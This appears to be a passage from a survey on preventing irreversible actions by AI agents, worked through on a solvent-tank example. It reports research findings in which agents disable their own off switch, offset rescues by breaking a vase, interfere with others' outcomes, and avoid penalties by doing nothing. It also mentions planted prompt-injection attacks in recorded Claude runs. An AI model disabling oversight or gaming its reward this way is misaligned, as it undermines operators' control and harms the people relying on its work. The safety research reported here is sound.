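Their registry covers 536 tools that agents use to work with files, databases, browsers and online services, with 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI assistant, mostly by approving its proposed ratings in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Of the 31 tools that the registry had called restorable, one kept that class. The review was not independent, since Sufi helped write the paper, but it shows how much a rating depends on what the rater assumes about recovery. Disagreement was worst in R1, the only class in which an agent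 may change something without asking.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the undo methods. A standard command for reversing a saved change in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, worked in ordinary cases but lost part of the record of an unfinished merge. Whether the "close tab" command could be undone depended on the browser and the page. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

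Undoing an action could also destroy changes that someone else had made since. When another person had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without changing anything if both edits were on the same line. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, even though the database then matched its original state exactly.

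To estimate how often such a system would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to follow. The classes, combined with a rule that tightens control over outgoing messages once the agent has read data, would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. Asking before every write would have caught 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the first policy would have produced only slightly more requests for approval than the second (1,904 against 1,895), or about 1.6 per run for each. But all 11 extra catches came from treating web page fetches as a possible way for data to leak, so they don't show how well the classes identify actions that nobody can undo.

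### The same rules at the tank

Neither team tested its rules on physical equipment, and the rules would go wrong in the tank example. A curator who thinks in terms of commands may list "close drain" as the exact inverse of "open drain", because it does reverse the valve's position. POLAR would then give the pair a score near 1 and allow the call, but closing the valve would not recover any solvent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a missing entry for an irreversible effect can lead to a false approval. The scoring works only if someone has already recognised that the drain leads to the sewer.

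The omission is more likely if the agent writes setpoints. The obvious inverse of setting a tank's level to zero is setting it back to 1,000 litres, but this does not recover the liquid if the controller emptied the tank through the drain. The entry therefore has to describe the plant's configuration, and someone has to update it whenever that configuration changes.

The R1 class in Reversibility Classes is hard to apply to draining, because no one can restore 1,000 litres of solvent from a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of physical state in R3 by default. This is cautious, but it places a harmless transfer between tanks in the same class as a hole drilled in scrap metal. An agent that must ask about every physical change gets no help in telling which ones matter. Draining could go into R4 as an unrecoverable loss, but again only if the person classifying it knows where the solvent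 goes.

The results of their experiments with later changes also apply to the plant, where the stakes are higher. Pumping the solvent back is a good undo at eleven o'clock, but after noon the cleaning crew may be inside the tank. If they are, pumping it back would put 1,000 litres of solvent on top of them, so a declared undo needs its own check that it is still safe.

The condition of the plant also changes the answer for one and the same command:

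| Command | Condition of the plant | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump to the holding tank | Holding tank empty, pump working in both directions | Yes, in 40 minutes |
| Pump to the holding tank | Holding tank contains another solvent | No, the two mix |
| Open the drain | Gate at the site boundary already shut | Largely, because the solvent stays on site |
| Open the drain | Gate open | Only if someone shuts it within six minutes |

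POLAR's conditional relation could express the difference between an empty and a full holding tank, and Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for how long an action can be undone. Both need current, correct information. In POLAR's tests, the program could read the state directly from a database, whereas a plant has gauges that stick and valves whose position nobody measures.

Besides recording the recovery window, the agent needs to calculate whether an undo would fit within it. The undo counts only if noticing the mistake, deciding what to do and carrying it out together take less time than the window allows. Suppose a reading from the sewer arrives every two minutes, an operator needs three minutes to respond, and the gate takes two minutes to close. The undo could take up to seven minutes, so if the window is six, the agent should treat draining as irreversible, even though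 the site has a working gate and a written procedure for using it.

Declared and learned methods could still be useful together, provided that their mistakes lead to needless tests and not to unchecked draining. Waghmare and Sufi treat unclassified commands as irreversible, which is a sensible start. Learned estimates from the plant's records could then help find one-way changes that the curator overlooked, and the undo could be tested in a simulation of the plant. A site might let a learned estimate raise an action's class automatically but require an engineer's approval to lower it.

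## Can a penalty for side effects make an agent keep its options open?

An agent may drain the tank even if it correctly predicts that this can't be undone, because its reward depends only on the tank's level and the time taken, not on where the solvent goes.

Current training rewards often have this gap. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) trains vision-language models to handle objects with a robot, and its reward is task success minus penalties for stalling and invalid tool calls. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes penalties for overlong answers, format violations and tool-call errors in the training of a language model. None of these terms would penalize a robot for breaking a cup on its way, unless the test of success included the cup.

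The works could reduce the agent's reward when solvent enters the sewer, but that would address only one harm. An action can have any number of effects, and a designer would have to anticipate every harmful one. Researchers have therefore looked for a side-effect penalty, a general reduction in reward for changes to the world that the task did not require.

### Measuring impact without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as U = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is the value of the task, *R* is the agent's impact on the world, and *μ* is the weight given to impact. They measured *R* against a world in which nobody had successfully turned the AI on. Because the two worlds will always differ in the position of some atoms, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing each one by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the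 air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of *R* is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these values. An AI that seized power would presumably disturb many of the variables, even though none of them measures power.

A large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty in any formula of this kind. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted the task reward, *u*, to have a maximum that the AI could easily get close to. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against subtracting violations from the reward and instead gives its agent separate value functions for reward and violations.

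### Relative reachability on the tank

Many tasks consist of changing the world, so later researchers penalised the loss of options instead of change as such. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily an agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. In a world without chance, the score is R(*s*; *x*) = *γ*^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps on the shortest route and *γ*, the discount factor, is at most 1. If there is no route, the score is 0. The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′* and averages the losses over all the states in the set *S*:

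d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

The agent's total reward is the task reward minus *β* times this penalty.

Suppose the tank problem has three states. The solvent is in its own tank (full), in the holding tank (held) or in the sewer (drained). Pumping in either direction takes one step and so does draining, which is possible only from the full state. With *γ* = 0.9, the scores are:

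| From | To full | To held | To drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Held | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Drained | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the untouched tank, shown in the first row. Moving the solvent loses 0.1 for the full state and 0.09 for the drained state, because the agent would have to pump the solvent back before draining it. The average loss is 0.19/3, or about 0.06. Draining loses 1 for the full state and 0.9 for the held state, an average of 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

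If draining earns a reward of 1.0, moving earns 0.8, and the agent receives the penalty once at the end of the job, it prefers moving when 0.8 − 0.063*β* is greater than 1.0 − 0.633*β*, which happens when *β* is above about 0.35. When *β* is above about 12.6, even the penalty for moving exceeds its reward, so the agent leaves the tank full.

The result depends on the agent being unable to get back from the drained state. The agent can also refill the tank from the supply line, so if the state description includes only the levels in the two tanks, the full state is one step from the drained state and the held state is two. The penalty for draining is then 0.19/3, the same as for moving, so no value of *β* will make the agent prefer moving to draining. It opens the drain unless *β* is above about 15.8, in which case it leaves the tank full.

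A simpler penalty would apply only when the agent loses the ability to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible step, so an agent that had to use up a drum of cleaning fluid anyway would receive no further penalty for draining the tank as well. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated board where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to push a box out of its way in one of two directions. Neither push allowed a return to the exact starting position, but one wedged the box in a corner permanently. The agent took the shorter path and wedged the box under the simpler penalty, but took the longer path and avoided this under relative reachability.

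### Goals in place of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. A designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect for goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, subtracts this from the task reward:

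*λ* × Σ |Q_*i*(*s*, *a*) − Q_*i*(*s*, nothing)| / Σ Q_*i*(*s*, nothing)

"Nothing" means taking no action at that step, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that different goals depend on the same things. A broken pump hinders most jobs in a plant, including ones the agent hasn't been told about. So an agent that stays able to do arbitrary jobs will probably stay able to do the job its designers should have specified.

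AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more than one that is about to stop, so a penalty only on losses gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. In a gridworld test, relative reachability and a losses-only version of AUP both disabled the switch, while full AUP, planning nine steps ahead, did not. The drawback is that useful changes are penalized more too. If relative reachability counted gains, the penalty for moving the solvent would rise from 0.06 to 0.10, and the penalty for draining would rise from 0.63 to 0.67.

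The future-task method starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone will want to do something else afterwards. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) add a reward for being able to do an unknown next task. At the end of the current job in state *s*, this reward is

*β* × Σ F(*i*) V_*i*(*s*)

where F(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next and V_*i*(*s*) is the same *γ*^*N* score, now for reaching that task's goal. If the next task is equally likely to need any of the three tank states, the sum is 0.93 with the tank full, 0.90 after moving the solvent and 0.33 after draining it. A second version credits a future task only as far as it would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

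### What should the agent's effects be measured against?

All these methods can give the agent bad incentives if the designer chooses the wrong baseline. The starting state is the easiest baseline to use, but a plant changes even when the agent does nothing. Suppose operators draw solvent from the tank all morning for production. If the baseline is the full tank at eight o'clock, every litre they draw adds to the agent's penalty, so the agent can limit its penalty by shutting their valve.

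In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested for this behaviour, which they call interference, in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. On a scale from 0 for undesired behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline scored 0, because it took the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it.

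The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes the incentive to interfere, since the diner eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a faulty timer is about to send a good batch of solvent to the sewer, and the agent is rewarded for pumping the batch to the holding tank in time. In the baseline, the batch is in the sewer. The published version of relative reachability applies its penalty at every step, so the agent loses about 0.06 per step for having saved the batch. It can end the penalty by pumping the solvent back and draining it.

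Krakovna and colleagues found that agents in their gridworld took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Their paper calls this offsetting. With a discount factor of *γ* = 1 and a penalty only for lost options, rescuing the vase incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty for a change applies once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing a rescue. Detecting delayed harm also requires an inaction rollout, which uses a model to predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from then on. AUP behaved as intended in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds when it had this baseline, rollouts and a perfect model of its world. With the starting state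 as its baseline, it failed two of them, and with the inaction baseline, it failed the one that tested for offsetting.

Even with rollouts, the penalty can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent some delayed harm. Suppose water has collected beneath the solvent, and the agent's task is to drain the water. The agent has to open the valve, then shut it before the solvent drains too. The rollout predicts that the solvent will be lost, so the agent is penalized for the loss when it opens the valve, whatever it does next. After that, losing the solvent is the default, and leaving the valve open adds no further penalty. Under AUP, the agent would even be penalized for shutting the valve, because doing so changes what it can achieve compared with standing by. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) make this argument with an agent that leaves a house door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase.

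They therefore recommended measuring from the start of the job, although they had favoured the stepwise baseline two years earlier. Getting both cases right is hard because shutting the valve and breaking the rescued vase both bring the world closer to the inaction baseline. A penalty that encourages one will tend to encourage the other unless it also distinguishes the effects the task called for from other effects.

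"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that a driver who does nothing has let go of the wheel. An agent that writes setpoints has a similar problem, because once it has set a tank's target level to zero, doing nothing lets the controller keep emptying the tank.

### SafeLife

The gridworlds have few states and usually one side effect each. SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark, is much more complex. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on their neighbours, so disturbing one cell can change a whole region. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns are fragile but do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the agent's presence has changed them, where 0 means no change.

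Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On boards where nothing changed by itself, the penalty reduced side effects but also performance. In the pattern-creation task, the strongest penalty cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.13 and performance from 0.48 to 0.27.

The penalty did worse on boards with spawners, which keep producing new yellow patterns at random. In the removal task, a mild penalty lowered the damage to green patterns from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised the disruption of yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed the new growth to bring the board back towards its starting state. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, an even milder penalty cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

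*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal that was not designed with safety in mind. A neural network learned to compress pictures of the board into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
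|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy static board | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, fuller static board | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns, static board | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, board with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Agents trained with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of the static boards, but they earned less reward, and usually none on boards with spawners. AUP's results are good for such an uninformative goal, though the researchers tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on. The results are also averages, so an agent at the works that causes 61% fewer side effects could still drain the tank.

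### Which losses count, and how much

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, which leads to odd penalties. Suppose the tank's hatch has a paper seal that anyone can break and nobody can restore. Each of the three solvent states can now occur with the seal intact or broken, which makes six states. With *γ* = 1, breaking the seal puts three of them out of reach, so the penalty is 3/6, or 0.50. Draining the tank puts four out of reach, so the penalty is 0.67. Breaking a paper seal is therefore penalised three quarters as much as losing 1,000 litres of solvent to the sewer. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. That would help, but it brings back some of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

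AUP has a corresponding problem with choosing auxiliary goals. Five random goals were enough in one of the small gridworlds. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but four or eight worked badly, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Random goals also protect only what the agent observes. If the goals depend only on tank levels, solvent in the sewer makes none of them harder to achieve.

In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest taking the goals from jobs the agent has already learned, so that it is penalized for anything that would interfere with them. At the works, these goals might be supplying a reactor with solvent in the afternoon and keeping sewer discharges within the permit, though the sewer goal would be included only if someone had thought of it.

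The designer also has to choose the weight of the penalty. For the 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included the side effects. A designer who does not know what the side effects will be cannot use such a measure. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works on the three-state tank, where the agent begins by moving the solvent once *β* falls below 12.6. But if the holding tank is out of service, the agent does nothing until *β* falls below 3 and then drains the tank, so the designer should try lowering the weight in a simulation first.

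Relative reachability is also impractical for large plants, because the exact method needs a score for every pair of states. Twenty tanks with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations, and more than 10^19 pairs. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the scores could handle that puzzle, and reduced the average number of side effects from 3 per run to 1.04. On the two-box version, the exact method caused no side effects, while the network averaged 0.53 per run.

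AUP scales better because it needs only one value function per goal, but the agent has to learn those functions before the penalty takes effect. In SafeLife, this took 1.1 million steps. The first 100,000 were random moves, which would be unsafe on real equipment.

### Language models and robots

Little work uses these penalties with language models or robots. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, concluded that researchers still had trouble defining low impact, let alone implementing it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) names side-effect penalties as a forerunner but trains its language-model agents differently. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise inaction baseline and counts only changes for the worse. Sorstkins and colleagues use a penalty that grows as the estimated chance of returning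 to an earlier state falls, but their agent stores its estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action, which is practical only in small worlds.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) deals with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. Designers could penalize an agent for losing empowerment, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty would miss an agent that destroys one option while creating another.

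In robotics, *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) comes close to the future-task idea. Its planner for a simulated robot adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one. In one example, an ordinary planner put a block in a region that the next task needed. This mistake was reversible, but the robot had to move the block again. The anticipatory planner avoided the second move by putting the block somewhere else in the first place, at a small extra cost.

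*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the most direct application to language models. It keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the value functions with scores from other models. In a text-based adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a weaker model rated the same actions for harm, honesty and similar qualities. The penalty is the total difference between an action's ratings and those of the default, here the action with the fewest ethical violations. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus *λ* times the penalty.

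The system also adjusts *λ*, raising it after a violation and lowering it a little after each safe step, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a target set by the user. With a target of 10%, the penalty cut the rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In a test on software repairs, some of which contained planted security flaws, a target of 5% cut the share of flawed repairs from 55% to 5%, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

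This way of setting *λ* suits frequent, minor harm much better than a drained tank. At the settings used in the game, one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each safe step lowers it by 0.01. After thousands of commands without an incident, the penalty would have almost no weight when the agent came to drain the tank, and *λ* would rise only after the loss. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

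The evidence is better for penalties on listed actions. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted from its reward whenever a fixed rule detected a destructive command, such as one that deletes a whole directory. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so we can't learn much from this test about whether the penalty hurts task performance. In a separate test, training on the penalty alone, with no task reward, reduced task success to zero in every run, because the model could most reliably avoid bad actions by doing nothing.

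A chemical plant could use the same approach for its known hazards, with a rule against opening the drain while the site boundary gate is open. Relative reachability and AUP are meant for hazards that nobody has listed. So far there is hardly any evidence of how well they would work for a language-model agent.

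## How can an agent learn by trial and error where some errors are permanent?

If an agent at the chemical works started learning by issuing random commands, as Turner and colleagues' agents did in SafeLife, it would soon open the drain and have no solvent left to practise on.

Trial and error stops working if one error ends the trial or destroys the equipment, because the agent never gets to practise avoiding that error. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that robot learning is often held up more by waiting for a person to reset the robot, which stops data collection altogether, than by collecting data slowly.

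Most proofs that an agent will explore efficiently assume that its environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that this is rarely true of physical systems, most of which would break before the agent had explored much.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

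Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies from which it can probably return to its home state. A policy is *δ*-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least *δ*. The agent picks the *δ*-safe policy that explores most.

An agent that doesn't know how its world works has to calculate the probability that it can return carefully. Suppose it can move solvent to the holding tank but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the return pump works. A broken pump fails every time, so the chance of return is 50%. But if the agent averages the two possibilities into one model, the modeled pump works on half of all attempts, and repeated attempts are certain to succeed eventually. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore calculate the chance of return in each possible world before averaging. They also require a single return policy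 for all of these worlds, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in. If one of two unmarked valves leads back and opening the wrong one loses the solvent, knowing that a way back exists doesn't help the agent choose.

Deciding whether a *δ*-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check, so their agent sometimes rejects a safe route.

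They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
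|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a required minimum chance of getting home, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the requirement improved exploration here. But a 98% requirement calculated from the averaged model did as badly as having none. The rover that explored best was allowed a 30% chance of never getting home, while a chemical plant would probably not accept even a 2% risk. No policy could meet a requirement of 100%.

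*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents *SafeMDP*, an algorithm that gives similar guarantees with less computation. *SafeMDP* starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands outwards, trying an action only once it has strong evidence that the action is safe.

### Learning the way back

The rover needed a model of all the terrains it might be on. Leave No Trace does without one by training two policies together, a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to bring everything back to the start. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value Q_reset(*s*, *a*) is the probability that a reset will succeed after action *a* in state *s*. The program checks this value before carrying out each action the forward policy proposes. If the value is below a threshold, Q_min, the program cancels the action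 and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, a person has to do a hard reset.

In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated arm pushing a puck needed half as many hard resets as in ordinary training to reach the same reward. A simulated robot running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many as in ordinary training and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

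The reset value is unreliable in states the agent hasn't seen before, so Eysenbach and colleagues usually trained 20 value functions and aborted if any fell below the threshold. With only one value function, the pushing agent failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets.

"Leave No Trace" acknowledges that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. And the agent has to recognise when it is back at the start. If it judged this by a tank's level gauge, a refill would count as a reset, and the early abort would never stop it from draining the tank.

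### Why a limit on average cost can permit a catastrophe

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. At each step, the agent receives a reward and a cost that measures harm. It is trained to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a limit *d*. Designers don't have to decide how much reward a litre of lost solvent is worth, which a side-effect penalty would require.

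Suppose the limit is an average loss of one litre of solvent a day. A policy that loses one litre every day meets the limit, and so does one that loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 1,000 litres on the other day.

Researchers sometimes add another layer of averaging when they score the learning process, by summing each episode's expected cost minus the budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that cautious episodes then cancel out dangerous ones, so an agent can alternate between the two and still have a total violation of zero. Summing only the positive differences avoids this.

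One remedy is to limit conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst share of runs. On the worst 1% of days, the dripping policy loses 1 litre on average and the draining policy loses 100, because it empties the tank on one in ten of those days. A CVaR limit of 10 litres would allow the drip and rule out the drain. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a CVaR limit. It also penalises the robot for coming too close to an obstacle, so the robot gets some warning before it collides. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), two earlier methods with CVaR limits broke their constraints less often than methods that limited the average.

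A CVaR limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the worst cases. In 100 days of practice, the draining policy has about a 90% chance of never draining the tank, and its record would then show no failures.

Another remedy is to limit the probability of an accident directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) extends a training method to limits such as "the chance of a collision during a run must be at most *δ*". The paper proves that if the first policy meets the limit, every later policy probably stays within a small margin of it. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs.

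Suppose the works allows each estimate of the accident probability a sampling error of at most one percentage point, and accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding that limit at each update. By the formula in the proof, it then needs at least 212,000 trial runs before every policy update, and more if the policy has many parameters. Only a simulator could supply that many.

### A second policy for emergencies

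*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) also limits the probability of a violation, but it trains one policy for the task and another for returning to safety. A third network, the safety critic, estimates how likely a violation is after each proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. It only has to reach a nearby state that is safe enough, whereas the reset policy in *Leave No Trace* has to return to the start.

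The safety critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the agent starts its task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers recorded these violations by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, but the method did much worse without this preparation.

They also tested it on a surgical research robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, but the robot still hit obstacles. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy had already taken over when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call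 a human supervisor instead. This would help at the tank only if the supervisor could respond within the recovery window.

### Shields

All the learned methods are least reliable at the beginning, when the agent has learned least. A filter, which is a separate program between the agent and the equipment, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. It lets safe commands through and blocks or changes the others.

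*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build such a filter, called a shield, from rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or shut for at least three seconds after each change.

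A program builds the shield by treating the problem as a game. At each step, the environment may do anything the model allows, and the shield then picks an action. The program finds the states from which the shield can always avoid breaking a rule, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. That level is harmless, but three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres before the valve may close again.

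The program built this shield in less than a second. In simulated tests on gridworlds, a car, a video game and the tank, shielded agents learned at least as well as unshielded ones and usually faster. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a similar result for a different filter. With a valid filter, agents in two simulated tasks had no violations and earned at least as much reward as agents trained by standard methods. With an approximate filter, they had some violations, but fewer than the agents trained by standard methods.

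The shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything the plant might do. If the plant does something the model leaves out, the construction counts the game as already won, and the shield no longer guarantees anything. Suppose a new pump raises the inflow to 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have to hold 102 litres.

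### A barrier for the tank

A shield of this kind works with a limited number of states and steps. Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that change continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states by a function *h* that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The controller may let *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In the simplest version, the condition is:

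d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

Suppose the works has a larger storage tank with a base of 10 square metres. Let *h* be the headroom, the distance in metres between the liquid and the highest permitted level. If the net inflow is *q* cubic metres per second, the headroom changes at a rate of −*q*/10 metres per second. With a rate constant *k* of 0.01 per second, the condition becomes −*q*/10 ≥ −0.01*h*, or:

*q* ≤ 0.1*h*

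So the net inflow may be at most 0.2 cubic metres per second with 2 metres of headroom, 0.05 with half a metre, and zero at the limit. An agent that always uses its full allowance halves the headroom about every 69 seconds but never uses it up. The filter changes commands as little as it can. With half a metre left, it reduces a command of 0.12 to 0.05 and leaves one of 0.03 unchanged.

The filter works only if the gauge is right. If the gauge shows 10 centimetres more headroom than there is, the filter lets the level approach 10 centimetres above the limit, which is one cubic metre too much. If the gauge sticks at half a metre of headroom, the filter keeps allowing 0.05 cubic metres per second, and the tank reaches its limit in 100 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the valve can cut the flow as soon as the filter signals, and that no unmeasured second pipe is filling the tank.

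The level also has to start within the limit. If it doesn't, the condition forces it back. At 10 centimetres above the limit, the filter requires a net outflow of at least 0.01 cubic metres per second. Ames and colleagues consider this correction a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. But it helps only if the works sets the limit some way below the rim, since pumping out the tank won't recover solvent that has already spilled.

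*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule now from states in which a controller can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. Similarly, if the sewer gate takes two minutes to close, the filter has to start closing it by minute four, even though no solvent will reach it until minute six.

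### A trusted controller in reserve

It is often impossible to prove that a complicated controller is safe. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes the Simplex design, which lets such a controller run with a simple, trusted controller in reserve. A monitor predicts the state each command would lead to and rejects the command if the trusted controller could not recover from that state.

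Sha describes the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The new controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older one could handle. To prove such a design safe, engineers must show that faults in the complicated controller cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the expected faults.

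The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller take over again later and retrains it in the meantime. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to prove the backup controller safe in advance and instead checks its commands during operation.

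Any version needs a backup controller that does no permanent harm itself. If the backup for an overfull solvent tank opens the drain, every switch to it sends solvent to the sewer. The backup should instead shut the supply valve, or pump the solvent to the holding tank if there is room.

### What the methods assume

| Method | What it must know about the plant | What its sensors must detect | Where it must start | What happens otherwise |
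|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration with a way back | Which worlds are possible, and how likely each is | Where the agent is and what is nearby | At a home state | The agent mistakes a dead end for a way back |
| Reset policy | Nothing at first | Whether everything is back at the start | In a state that people can restore | A loss passes for a successful reset |
| Limit on cost | Nothing, but it needs many trials | Every cost | With a safe policy, if no violation is allowed | The agent breaks the limit while learning it |
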